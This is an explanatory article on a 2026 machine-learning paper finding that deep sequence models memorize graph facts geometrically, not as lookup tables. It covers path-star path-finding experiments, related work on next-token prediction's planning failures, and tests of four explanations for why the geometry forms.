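# Vaishnavh Nagarajan and co-authors on geometric memorization in deep sequence models

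## Storing facts in a model's weights, and the path-star problem of 2024

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* is a 2026 machine-learning paper by Shahriar Noroozizadeh, Vaishnavh Nagarajan, Elan Rosenfeld and Sanjiv Kumar on how neural networks store facts. They argue that a model trained to memorize single facts, such as which country borders which, often builds something closer to an atlas than to a lookup table. Each country gets a position, and the positions reflect the layout of the whole map, including how countries that never appeared together in training relate to each other. This makes some multi-step questions easy to learn. They link the atlas's shape to the leading eigenvectors of the graph (patterns that describe its large-scale layout), partly by studying a simple two-layer model of the Node2Vec type, but they find no good explanation of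 why training produces an atlas when a lookup table would suffice. Noroozizadeh, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, interned at Google with Nagarajan, a research scientist there. The preprint appeared in October 2025, and Nagarajan also lists a NeurIPS 2025 workshop version, whose title lacks the words "tend to". The preprint was revised in December 2025 and May 2026, and the paper was published at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference.

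### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text from a fixed vocabulary. In the experiments discussed here, each token is the name of one node in a graph, a set of nodes joined by links called edges. This section uses a five-node graph as its example. Its root, R, leads to A and then B, and also to C and then D. This is a small path-star graph, in which d separate paths of equal length branch out from a root and each path ends in a leaf. Here d is 2 and the leaves are B and D.

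The model represents each token by an embedding, a list of learned numbers (a vector). It uses other learned numbers, the weights, to turn the embeddings of the tokens read so far into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Next-token training adjusts the embeddings and weights in small steps so that the token that comes next in the training text scores higher. After enough examples of the pair "A B", the model gives B a high score after reading A.

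The model can get the graph from its prompt or from its weights. If the prompt lists the four edges along with a question about them, the information is in-context, and the next prompt may hold a different graph. The information is in-weights if the model memorized the four edges through repetition in training and the prompt contains only the question. A chatbot uses in-weights information to name the capital of France, and in-context information to answer a question about clause nine of a contract that the user has pasted in.

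### Associative memory

The standard theoretical picture of in-weights storage is the associative memory, a lookup table held in a weight matrix W. Write Φ(u) for the embedding of token u. On reading u, the model gives token v the score

Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where W = Σ Φ(x) Φ(y)ᵀ, summed over all edges (x, y).

Each term Φ(x)Φ(y)ᵀ is an outer product, a matrix whose entries are the products of each number in Φ(x) with each number in Φ(y). The embeddings are random or mutually orthogonal (at right angles), so W stores all the information about the graph.

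Three nodes are enough to work this by hand. Take the path R–A–B, store each edge in both directions, and let Φ(R) = (1,0,0), Φ(A) = (0,1,0) and Φ(B) = (0,0,1). Each outer product then puts a single 1 into the matrix, and the sum of the four is:

| Token read | Score of R | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With these embeddings, W is the adjacency matrix of the graph, a table with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 elsewhere. Given A, the model scores both neighbours 1. Given B, it scores A 1 and R 0, the same score it would give a node a hundred links away or one with no connection to B. To find that B leads back to R, a model has to use the table twice, first from B to A and then from A to R.

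A d-dimensional space has room for only d orthogonal embeddings, but when d is large, it can hold far more than d random vectors that are nearly orthogonal. Because they are not exactly orthogonal, there is cross-talk, meaning that every other stored pair adds a small error to each score. The lookup works as long as the combined error is smaller than the right answer's lead. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that with random embeddings, a d-by-d matrix can store on the order of d² associations, up to logarithmic factors, provided no two inputs share an answer. Storage therefore grows about linearly with the number of parameters. They proved a similar result for the MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately. When they trained both kinds of memory, the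 measured capacities matched the predicted scaling.

Nichani and colleagues point out that a single step of gradient descent also produces the whole lookup table if the training objective is to raise the total score of all the stored pairs. That total is linear in W, so its gradient is the sum of outer products itself. They keep the embeddings fixed, reasoning that the entire network uses them and one subtask cannot reshape them.

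By a counting argument, any model needs on the order of F log F parameters to hold F arbitrary facts, and the construction of Nichani and colleagues misses that rate by several logarithmic factors. In July 2026, Garcia, Liu and colleagues gave a recipe in *MLPs are Hebbians* that reaches it without training. The recipe passes each key (say, the embedding of "France") through two random matrices, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and then sums outer products with the values ("Paris") as before. In effect, this squares the dot product between a query and a stored key, so an accidental overlap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.01 while an exact match stays at 1. The best variant needs 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than the earlier construction for the same number of facts. In an accompanying post, *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues report that the recipe comes within six to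 ten times of what MLPs trained by gradient descent achieve.

Their theory also covers embeddings that are spread unevenly, and it says that keys or values interfere more when they are crowded together. That is surely right for arbitrary facts. But it means that the clustering Noroozizadeh and colleagues regard as a form of storage is a drawback in this theory.

*Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, October 2026) studies Muon, an optimizer that evens out the strength of the different directions in each weight update. It uses the factual-recall task of Nichani and colleagues, in which a subject and a relation (France, capital) determine an answer. When subjects outnumber relations, plain gradient descent learns what depends on the relation well before what depends on the subject. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, what depends on the subject takes about twice as long to learn,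 and Muon nearly closes the gap. Here too the embeddings are orthonormal and fixed, so the model could not form a map even if training would otherwise produce one.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues accept the associative account for disjoint facts. The pairing of France with Paris gives no information about Japan and Tokyo, so a table of such pairs leaves nothing out. They think a second account is necessary for facts like the edges of a graph, which share nodes and chain together.

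### The path-star failure

Their test case comes from an earlier negative result. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) tried to make precise the common complaint that models trained on the next token cannot plan. The usual argument was that errors compound, so that at a 1% error rate per token, an answer of 200 tokens will very probably contain a mistake. They replied that this argument concerns only the execution of a plan and assumes that training produced a good next-token predictor. The path-star task was their counterexample to that assumption.

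In this task, the prompt gives the graph in context by listing its edges in random order. It also names the root and one leaf, and the model must write out the path between them. For the running example with goal B, the answer is R, A, B. Every prompt has fresh node labels, so the model has to learn a procedure instead of memorizing a map. The only real choice is the first token, meaning the first node after the root, which here is A or C.

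Training goes wrong in two stages. Teacher forcing causes the first. This is the standard practice of showing the model the correct earlier part of an answer while it learns to predict the next token. When the model learns to produce B, it already sees A, so it can look up the one edge that leads out of A and copy the node at the other end, ignoring the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer. The rule is simple and fits every node after the first, and the model learns it early.

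That leaves the first token to be learned alone. The root has d children, so copying does not help, and the later nodes, which could have taught the model how the path's nodes connect, no longer produce any error to learn from. To choose correctly, the model must trace the path from the leaf back to the first node within a single prediction, using one lookup per link. Suppose it has ten candidate operations for each lookup, such as "find this node in the edge list and take the token k places before it" for various k. Five lookups then allow 100,000 combinations. A combination with one wrong step reaches an arbitrary node and scores no better than one with five wrong steps, so the gradient does not show which combinations are nearly right. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude, under simplifying assumptions, that the search takes time exponential in the length of the path.

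Their experiments closely match this explanation. They trained small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba (a recurrent architecture without attention) on 200,000 graphs of one shape, then tested them on new graphs of the same shape. Models that fitted the training data perfectly still found the right path in only about 1/d of the test cases, the same rate as guessing a branch. To check for the cheat, the two researchers inserted a random child of the root into the answer, as if it were correct. In almost all settings, the models followed that branch to its end nearly every time, regardless of the goal in the prompt.

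The failure is remarkable because the task is easy from the other end. Every node except the root has exactly one parent, so B leads back only to A, and A only to R. Reversing that list gives the answer without any choices along the way. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models to write the path backwards, even small ones trained from scratch succeeded. They also tried "teacherless" training, which removes the cheat by hiding the correct answer behind dummy tokens. On most graphs, the models could not even fit the training data this way. On some of the easier graphs they succeeded, and they learned the nodes near the leaf first, as expected if they were working backwards. The architecture can therefore represent the solution and gradient descent can find it, which points to the training objective as the cause of the failure.

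### Hardness and remedies since 2024

Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) supported the second stage with a proof in *The Belief State Transformer*. They showed that once a model has perfected the cheat, learning the correct path is at least as hard as learning parity, which means determining whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Parity is known to be hard to learn with gradient-based training. Flipping any one bit flips the answer, so a nearly correct rule does no better than guessing. Their remedy adds a second encoder that reads the sequence from its end, and trains the model to predict the token before a suffix as well as the token after a prefix. It solved all three graph shapes they tried, the largest of which had two paths of twenty nodes. Without either addition, accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

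Others have kept the ordinary transformer and added to its objective. In multi-token prediction, extra output heads predict tokens further ahead. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, ask for less: one additional head ranks the tokens in the vocabulary by how soon they will appear. They trained small transformers on 300,000 graphs of each shape, where G(d, l) has d paths of l nodes, counting the root. Test accuracy in percent was:

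| Training objective | G(3,3) | G(3,5) | G(5,3) | G(5,5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 33.8 | 32.5 | 19.5 | 0.1 |
| Multi-token, two heads | 100 | 59.0 | 19.6 | 0.1 |
| Multi-token, four heads | 100 | 100 | 100 | 19.5 |
| Token order | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Most of the failed models have an accuracy of about 1/d. The 0.1% on G(5,5) is far lower, so those models presumably had not even learned to follow a branch reliably. The success of token-order prediction fits the 2024 diagnosis, because the ranking required at the root already includes the later nodes of the path, which restores the lost supervision.

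*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves how multi-token prediction works in a simplified two-layer transformer, on a graph of the same shape as the running example. The first layer learns to attend to the goal, and the second then follows the edge that points to it. The extra head gives the first layer its own training signal, whereas next-token training mixes the signals for the two layers. In experiments with two paths of five nodes, predicting one additional token raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. On binary trees, where every step is a real choice and the cheat is useless, models do begin to learn with next-token training. Multi-token training still does better in most settings, so blocking the cheat cannot be its only benefit.

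Less conventional training methods also work. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports strong results from 200,000 samples for models that also predict their own next internal state. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), models that fill in masked tokens in any order reach near-perfect accuracy on G(5,5), which has five paths of five nodes, though training is unstable from run to run. All these graphs are tiny (G(5,5) has 21 nodes), and every remedy changes what the model has to predict but leaves the graph in the prompt. Noroozizadeh and colleagues kept next-token training and moved the graph into the weights. With that change, next-token training succeeds on graphs of tens of thousands of nodes.

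## Path-finding over a graph stored in the weights

The experiment in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* uses a single path-star graph with fixed node labels throughout training. The prompt contains no edges, yet the model has to write the path forwards from the root.

### The task and the models

Training mixes two kinds of example. In edge memorization, the prompt is a node and the target is one of its neighbours. For the five-node graph of the first section, the sequences are "R A", "A B", "R C", "C D" and their reverses. In path-finding, the prompt is a leaf and the target is the whole path from the root to that leaf, so the target for B is R, A, B. The prompt omits the root because it is always the same.

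Noroozizadeh and colleagues train a model to find paths to 75% of the leaves and test it on the rest. If D is a test leaf, the edges R–C and C–D appear many times in training, but no training sequence contains both R and D. To answer correctly, the model has to combine these separately learned edges before it writes the first token.

The main model, trained from scratch, is a 12-layer Transformer with eight attention heads and embeddings of 384 numbers (784 for the largest graph). It uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens. The second model is a Mamba of comparable depth and width. Both train for 50,000 passes through the data, though accuracy starts to climb after a couple of thousand.

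Two choices make training smoother. The researchers interleave edges and paths, because when the model learned the edges first and the paths afterwards, its accuracy rose high but soon collapsed. They also place pause tokens, which are dummy tokens, between the leaf and the answer. These give the model extra positions to compute in, and its predictions there don't count towards the loss. The model learns faster with more pauses, and the default settings use as many pauses as the path has nodes (five, six or ten).

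### Accuracy on graphs of up to 90,000 nodes

Because the paths share the root, a graph G(d, l) has d(l − 1) + 1 nodes. With 10,000 paths of six nodes, that makes 50,001 nodes, and a model that picks a branch at random is right 0.01% of the time. The paper gives the size of its largest graph as 10,000 nodes in one place and 50,000 in another, so the sizes below are calculated from its table of hyperparameters. All accuracies are percentages on held-out leaves, and "first token only" refers to separate models, described below.

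| Graph | Nodes | Chance | Transformer, full path | Transformer, first token only | Mamba, full path | Mamba, first token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(5,000, 5) | 20,001 | 0.02 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| G(10,000, 6) | 50,001 | 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| G(10,000, 10) | 90,001 | 0.01 | 40 | 57 | 80 | 64 |

Even the weakest of these results is far above chance. The largest graph has 2,500 test leaves, and the Transformer gets about 1,000 of them right, where guessing would average 0.25. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also trained Transformers on the in-context task, using graphs with 2, 10 and 20 paths. Those models scored 50%, 10% and 5%, exactly what guessing would achieve.

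The Transformer and Mamba learn the nodes of a path in no particular order, which counts against one possible explanation for why the 2024 failure does not recur. The explanation is that the Clever Hans cheat is harder to learn when the edges are in the weights, so the later nodes would keep producing errors to learn from and the model could discover the backwards route from leaf to root. If so, it should learn the nodes nearest the leaf first, as the teacherless models of 2024 did.

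The researchers then trained new models on the edges and the first token alone, leaving out the later nodes, so that for leaf B the only target is A. The "first token only" columns above show that accuracy is still 100% on the two smaller graphs. When they repeated this with the graph given in-context, the models did no better than guessing.

On the largest graph, supervision from the later nodes may help somewhat. A Mamba that gets 80% of full paths right must get at least 80% of first tokens right, and the Mamba trained on first tokens alone reached 64%. We can't make the same comparison for the Transformer, because a full path can also fail at a later node. Still, the Transformer's 57% and the Mamba's 64% are thousands of times the chance rate, and neither model's training ever included an intermediate node as part of a path.

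### Why this should be hard for a lookup table

A model that stores the edges in an associative memory has to trace the path back from the leaf one recall at a time. The paper describes this as composing up to ten recalls, though a path of ten nodes strictly needs only eight, since the chain runs from the tenth node to the second.

Transformers can easily express a chain of this length, but finding it by gradient descent is hard when only the end result provides feedback. This is the same search problem as in the 2024 task. With ten candidate operations for each recall, eight recalls allow 100 million combinations.

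Earlier successes at implicit reasoning (reasoning over stored facts without writing out the steps) involved easier tasks. Khona and colleagues reported path-finding on in-weights graphs of about 200 nodes, but their paths varied in length, so the short ones could act as a curriculum for the long ones. Their test paths also overlapped with the training paths, so a model could combine pieces it had already seen. Other positive results involved only two hops, which require little search. In the path-star graph, by contrast, all paths are equally long and share only the root. Training on the first token alone also removes supervision of the intermediate steps.

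Noroozizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that this argument for hardness is an intuition. Most theorems about learning compositions show that some function in a large class is hard to learn, without showing that any particular one is. Recent proofs show hardness for one fixed function, parity over all the bits, and carry over to composition in-context, but nobody has connected them to composition in-weights. Gradient descent may still have some way to chain recalls from a table that it trains itself.

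To test this, the researchers froze a Transformer's embeddings at their random starting values, which forced the model to store the edges in its other layers, and trained the remaining weights on the path-star task. Success would have meant that the model had either built a geometry in a later layer or learned to chain lookups. The model failed, even after 50,000 epochs and a hyperparameter search.

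They call this preliminary evidence and leave a full proof of the negative result to future work. That caution is justified because training can fail for other reasons, such as a learning rate outside the range they searched. They also give no figure for how well the frozen model had memorized the edges of the large graph, and a model that has not stored the edges cannot chain them. Still, the control makes the lookup account harder to defend, since the same architecture solves the task when its embeddings can be trained.

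### Geometric memory

The alternative is that the embeddings themselves store the graph. Noroozizadeh and colleagues say that a model has memorized a graph geometrically if the score it gives node v after reading node u reflects how close the two are in the graph, including when they are several links apart. In an associative memory, the score is high for neighbours only. The simplest geometric form is

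score of v given u = Φ(u) · Φ(v),

the dot product of the two embeddings, with no matrix W in between. Two vectors have a large dot product when they are long and point in similar directions.

The five-node graph fits into two dimensions. Let Φ(R) = (1, 1), Φ(A) = (2, 0), Φ(B) = (2, −1), Φ(C) = (0, 2) and Φ(D) = (−1, 2). These numbers are picked by hand for illustration, and they give the following scores:

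| Token read | R | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 5 | −2 | −4 |

Given B, the scores of the other nodes fall with each additional link: 4 for A, 1 for R, −2 for C and −4 for D. The lookup table would give A a score of 1 and the other three a score of 0. So the arrangement contains the edges, since neighbours always outrank the other nodes, and it also shows that B is farther from D than from C, which no single edge states. (A node's highest score can go to itself, as it does for B. The researchers suggest that some extra circuit could correct for this and treat it as a detail.)

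If B is the goal, the first token must be a child of the root, so the choice is between A and C. B's score is 4 with A and −2 with C, so the answer is A. In a graph this small, A is also B's parent, so one lookup would have found it. But if there were seven more nodes between A and B, all with embeddings near those two, the path would have ten nodes, as in the largest graph. A lookup table would then need eight recalls in a row, while the geometric memory would still need only one comparison of the root's children to find the one closest to the leaf.

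In 384 dimensions, 10,000 paths cannot all point at right angles to each other, but the comparison still works as long as each leaf is closer to its own first node than to the other 9,999.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues compare the two memories to data structures, which can hold the same contents but be slow or quick to search depending on how those contents are arranged. By their account, the geometric arrangement reduces the difficulty of learning the first token from exponential in the path length to constant. This assumes that the model has already built the geometry while memorizing edges, so a good explanation has to include why memorizing edges would produce it.

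### Do the trained embeddings look like this?

The embeddings reflect the graph's structure, at least for the pairs of nodes that matter most. A heatmap shows the cosine distance between the embedding of each path's leaf (rows) and the embedding of each path's first node (columns). This distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. If the embeddings were arbitrary, the map would look like noise. The trained Transformer's map instead has a clear diagonal line, which means that the leaf of a path lies closer to that path's own first node than to the first nodes of other paths. Mamba's heatmap has the same diagonal. When the researchers project all the embeddings into two dimensions with UMAP, a standard visualization method, the paths form separate clusters.

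The heatmap is better evidence than the flattened picture. The researchers warn that flattening adds some global structure of its own, so the picture can look more orderly than the data. They also note that embeddings can be organized locally but not globally. If the nodes along a path had the embeddings (1,1,0,0), (0,1,1,0) and (0,0,1,1), each would resemble its neighbours, but the first and third would have nothing in common. Such embeddings could not produce the heatmap's diagonal, because even in the graph with the shortest paths, the leaf is three links from the first node. The diagonal also appears for paths that the model never saw in path-finding.

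A diagonal shows that the information is in the embeddings, but it doesn't quite show that the model uses it to choose the first token. The closest thing to a causal test is the frozen-embedding control, in which the model failed when its embeddings were kept from changing. The two results fit together well, although scrambling the geometry of a trained model and measuring how much its performance dropped would be a more direct test.

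If this account is right, some existing theory needs to be re-examined, including Nagarajan's own. In *Roll the Dice & Look Before You Leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) discussed the limits of next-token prediction, partly on open-ended tasks that draw on facts stored in the weights. Noroozizadeh and colleagues say that the paper's theoretical arguments assume the associative view. They add that the paper's next-token model had more than trivial success on the in-weights task, and that geometric memory could be the reason.

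### Reverse edges and branching graphs

To succeed on the large graphs, the Transformer had to be trained on both forward edges (from parent to child) and backward edges (from child to parent). With forward edges only, it struggled to produce paths in either direction. With backward edges only, it could produce some paths from leaf to root, mainly on the smaller of these graphs, but failed at the forward task.

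They connect this dependence on reverse edges to the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned to produce v after u cannot produce u after v. The reverse edges do not reveal the answer, since each still links only two neighbours. But the simplest form of geometric memory does not explain why they are needed. A dot product is the same in both directions, so a model that stored "A B" purely as Φ(A) · Φ(B) would also have stored "B A". Either forward edges alone do not produce a good geometry on large graphs, or they produce one that the model cannot read starting from the leaf, a token that never appears as an input in forward edges. The researchers leave both possibilities open. They did find a geometry on small graphs with edges in one direction only, so size may matter.

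The path-star graph is also unusual in having only one real choice. To make the task harder, Noroozizadeh and colleagues built tree-star graphs, in which every node between the root and the leaves has two children, so the path can go wrong at each step. In one split of the data, they held out some of the leaves, so a test path could share its early nodes with training paths. In the other, they held out whole branches of the root, so there was no such overlap. Edge memorization still covered every node. The Transformer beat chance under both splits, but the second was much harder. They describe these accuracies as "non-trivial", a weaker result than the 100% on the first two path-star graphs. This suggests that the earlier success comes partly from how easy the path-star graph is to arrange, since each path can be one tight cluster, whereas a branching tree needs clusters within clusters.

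In another negative result, Siwei Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models on in-weights graphs of fewer than 500 nodes and found that the models could reproduce paths and parts of paths they had already seen, but could not produce new ones. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that these results differ from their own because Wang's models were not trained to memorize edges, but they have not tested this.

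### Facts in natural language

In all these graphs, each entity is one token and each fact is a pair of tokens. In natural language, a name may take several tokens, and a text can state the same fact in many ways. The models are also small and have no pretraining, so the experiments do not show what a large language model does with the facts in its training data.

The nearest equivalent in language is the two-hop question, such as Press and colleagues' example asking for the calling code of Frida Kahlo's birthplace. A model that answers without first writing down where she was born has to combine two stored facts. Noroozizadeh and colleagues review studies that found limited or mixed success with such questions. Models can learn to combine synthetic facts this way, but they need exponential amounts of data, a curriculum or very long training. Xinyi Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a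 larger model can be worse at this kind of reasoning, perhaps because of "excessive memorization". On the geometric account, this would mean that the model relies too much on a lookup table. All of these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

The gap has several possible causes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues mention the reversal curse and the lack of extra computation, such as pause tokens provide. The reversal curse matters here because ordinary text often states a fact in only one direction. The questions also differ. Every link in a path-star graph is of the same type, so knowing which nodes are close is enough. A question about Kahlo names two specific relations, birthplace and calling code, and closeness alone would not distinguish Mexico City's calling code from its mayor.

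## Tests of four explanations for the geometry

A lookup table and a geometry can both rank every node's neighbours first, so either is enough to memorize the edges. Edge memorization doesn't reward knowledge of distant nodes, yet models usually learn the geometry. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this the memorization puzzle. In the lay summary of *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, they guess that a machine-learning scientist would say the table is too cumbersome for the model to capture or too hard to find during training. They tested four explanations of this general kind, found none of them adequate, and write that "as of now, we don't know" why the geometry appears.

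Much of the testing uses four tiny graphs: a path-star graph with four short paths, a 4×4 grid, a 15-node cycle and an irregular graph in two separate pieces. The training data contains only edges, normally in both directions, and training continues until the model scores each node's neighbours above all other nodes. Besides a small Transformer and a small Mamba, the researchers use TinyNN, a network without attention that consists of the embeddings, one trainable matrix W, and the same embeddings again to score the output. The score of v given u is Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v). If the embeddings stay frozen at random values, only W can store the edges, so the result has to be a lookup table. If the embeddings can train, TinyNN could end up with either a lookup table or a geometric memory.

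### Training on multi-step questions

One possible explanation is that the path-finding examples force the model to build a geometry, since geometries had already been found in models trained on arithmetic, path-finding and two-hop questions. The main experiments gave some reason to doubt this, because the held-out paths have a geometry too. When the model trains on first tokens alone, the nodes in the middle of each path also still take their places in the geometry.

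A cleaner test is to remove the path-finding examples from training. When the researchers trained the Transformer only on the edges of the large path-star graph, its heatmap still had the diagonal line, though it was fainter than before. Mamba's line was much stronger under the same conditions. On the tiny graphs, all three architectures formed a geometry from edges alone. In the Transformer trained on the cycle, the similarity between two nodes' embeddings falls gradually as the nodes get farther apart on the ring, so the embeddings encode distance as well as adjacency.

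The researchers also took a model that had memorized only the edges and fine-tuned it to find paths. They used a learning rate of 0.01 in the first phase and 0.00005 in the second. They describe the second phase as training on the first token alone in the main text, but as the ordinary path-finding task in the appendix. This is the edges-first training whose accuracy reached a high peak and soon collapsed. They attribute the collapse to the known damage that fine-tuning does to stored facts. Reporting the peak of an unstable run overstates the result, but a model guessing among thousands of branches could not have reached that peak by chance.

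Fine-tuning itself includes path examples, so this experiment can't prove that the whole geometry existed beforehand. But together with the edges-only heatmaps, it is strong evidence that multi-step training is unnecessary for the geometry. Path examples do seem to sharpen the Transformer's geometry, which supports a weaker version of the explanation.

### Room for a lookup table

Another possible explanation is that the model lacks the capacity to store a table. Noroozizadeh and colleagues first test this by estimating the capacity. A result from Nichani and colleagues implies that one layer with embeddings of 384 numbers can store about 384², or 147,000, associations. The graph with 10,000 paths of six nodes has 50,000 edges, or 100,000 counting both directions. The estimate is rough because the result ignores logarithmic factors and does not cover associations that share an answer, and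 in this graph the root is a correct answer for 10,000 nodes.

Their main evidence is a direct test on the tiny graphs. The models still fit all the edges when the embeddings are frozen and everything else is unchanged, yet the same models form a geometry when the embeddings can train. A lack of capacity therefore can't explain the geometry. Narrow embeddings don't force it either, since TinyNN's embeddings have 512 numbers each for a graph of 15 nodes. Cutting the embeddings to 32 numbers on the path-star and grid graphs left both results intact.

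The remaining explanation is regularizers, the parts of a training recipe that discourage some solutions the model could otherwise express. Weight decay pulls all the weights towards zero, and dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Either might penalize a table even when the model has room for one. To check, the researchers trained TinyNN on the cycle without either and measured the outcome with what they call the geometric margin.

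To compute it, they rewrite W in terms of the main directions of the embedding matrix (its singular vectors) and delete every entry that links two different directions. The scores then depend only on how the embeddings are arranged, apart from a scale and a sign for each direction. For each node, they subtract the highest score of any non-neighbour from the lowest score of any neighbour, and the margin is the smallest of these differences over the whole graph. In the five-node example of the previous section, the margin is 1, ignoring each node's score with itself. The root's score is 2 with its neighbours A and C and 1 with B and D, and every other node has a wider gap.

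A positive margin means the embeddings alone are enough to recover every edge. A negative margin is harder to interpret, because another choice of scales and signs might have worked. Without weight decay or dropout, the margin on the cycle was 7.87, so a geometry can form without either regularizer.

The large-graph runs used weight decay of 0.01 but no dropout. All the evidence that a geometry needs no regularizer therefore comes from tiny graphs. For the large graphs, the claim that a table would fit rests mostly on the loose count above.

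### Speed of discovery

Gradient descent might simply find the geometry sooner. In classification, networks take longer to fit randomly assigned labels, which they can only memorize, than natural ones. On the tiny graphs the order seems to be reversed. With frozen embeddings and a learning rate of 0.1, TinyNN memorized the edges of every graph in two steps of gradient descent, each step using all the edges at once. With trainable embeddings, a geometry took about 200 steps to appear at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01. (The main text gives 100.)

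The figures of two and 200 steps are hard to compare directly because they come from separate runs. The two-step run could not have formed a geometry, because its embeddings were frozen. When the researchers tried its learning rate with trainable embeddings, the rate was too high for a geometry to form. A higher learning rate can also move the weights further in each step. Multiplying the number of steps by the learning rate gives a rough measure of how far training can move the weights, and by that measure two steps at 0.1 equal 200 steps at 0.001.

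Width also affects how quickly the frozen version memorizes. When TinyNN had embeddings of 32 numbers, the frozen version needed roughly 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 to memorize the path-star and grid graphs, so the researchers limit the two-step result to sufficiently wide models. The models trained on the large path-star graphs use a few hundred numbers per embedding for tens of thousands of nodes. These conditions are far from those under which the table forms almost at once, and nobody has measured how long each of the two memories takes to form there.

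The two-step run shows that a wide model can easily reach a lookup table, so a lack of accessible alternatives does not explain why training ends in a geometry. The paper also makes a stronger claim, that models typically store facts in a table first and reorganize them later. The run does not establish this, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues rely on indirect evidence from earlier work to support it. In studies of two-hop reasoning, Transformers fitted the single facts long before they could combine them. Language models also learn which words tend to follow which before their representations become organized. The researchers' intuition is that the table copies what is on the surface of the data, while the geometry has to be worked out from it.

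### Compactness

Gradient descent often reaches simple solutions without being instructed to, so over a long run it might compress the lookup table into a geometry. This explanation assumes that the geometry is the shorter description, as it appears to be, but Noroozizadeh and colleagues reject that premise.

When data follow a pattern, describing the pattern can take far less space than listing the data. A straight line that separates two classes takes the same few numbers to describe however many points there are, while a table of the points grows with each new one. The edges of a path-star graph have no such redundancy. No edge can be inferred from the others, so any form of memory grows with the graph.

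For the graph with 10,000 paths of six nodes, a table that stores each of the 50,000 edges in one direction must record one of 50,001 nodes per edge. Each record takes log₂ 50,001, or about 15.6 bits, for a total of 0.78 million bits. For the geometry, the researchers imagine giving each path its own direction and each node one of six positions along it. Taken literally, this needs 10,000 dimensions, but the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma allows 10,000 well-separated directions to fit into a number of dimensions proportional to log₂ 10,000, which is about 13.3. At log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits per dimension, each node takes about 34 bits and the whole graph about 1.7 million. This estimate ignores the constant of proportionality, which in practice would make the geometry even larger.

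Storing each edge in both directions doubles the size of the table, because the edge then appears in the entries of both its nodes. The geometry stays the same size because a dot product is symmetric, though it would double if the model used different embeddings for input and output. The second row below applies the same formulas to the 15-node cycle, with two dimensions per node.

| Bits needed | Table, one direction | Table, both directions | Geometry |
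|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 paths of six nodes | 0.78 million | 1.56 million | 1.72 million |
| 15-node cycle | 59 | 117 | 87 |

On the path-star graph, the geometry is a longer description than the table, whether the table stores edges in one direction or both. On the cycle, the geometry is shorter than the two-way table, so doubling the table can make the geometry the shorter description. The researchers anticipate this objection and point out that a geometry forms on small graphs even from edges in one direction only, when the table is not doubled.

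Nagarajan and his co-authors also compare ℓ₂ norms. The ℓ₂ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and weight decay keeps it small. If neighbours must outscore non-neighbours by at least 1, the table needs a norm of at most √50,000, and the geometry needs at least √50,001. Both are about 224. Storing both directions raises the table's figure to 316, and counting the table's own embeddings would add another modest factor. A preference for small norms could in principle act on even a modest difference, but this gap does not grow with the graph, whereas the gap does grow with the data when the data follow a pattern.

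Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, reach a related result for facts with several relations, such as a person's birthplace and occupation. In their construction, each person's embedding contains codes for all of that person's attributes, and a small MLP selects the requested one. For N people and R relations, the embedding length and the MLP width need to be proportional to only R log N. The total number of parameters is still similar to that of a lookup table, because the facts are stored in the embeddings and there are N of them. When Ravfogel and colleagues gave a trained model suitable embeddings for a new set of facts, its frozen MLP retrieved the facts without further training.

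One could still argue that the geometry is compact in the layers between the embeddings, but that argument would need a reason why training would make those layers compact and not the embeddings. Bits and norms are only two ways to measure complexity, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues say a subtler measure may explain the puzzle. Their main example, which they have not tested, is flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly.

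### What shifts the balance on the cycle

Under some training settings, TinyNN learns a lookup table instead of a geometry. The researchers trained it on the cycle with different settings, always for 10,000 steps and with embeddings of 512 numbers. In the table below, "starting scale" is the standard deviation of the embeddings' random initial values.

| Starting scale | Learning rate | Regularizer | Result |
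|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | None | Geometry (margin 7.87) |
| 0.02 | 0.0001 | None | Weaker geometry |
| 1 | 0.0001 | None | Lookup table (margin −0.75) |
| 1 | 0.1 | None | More geometric |
| 1 | 0.0001 | Weight decay of 10 | More geometric |
| 1 | 0.001 | Dropout of 0.4 | More geometric |

In the third row, the negative margin is a sign of a lookup table. So are the embeddings, which stayed nearly orthogonal and did not align with any of the graph's eigenvectors more than the others. The starting scale of 0.02 is usual for GPT-style models, though one passage of the paper gives it as 0.2.

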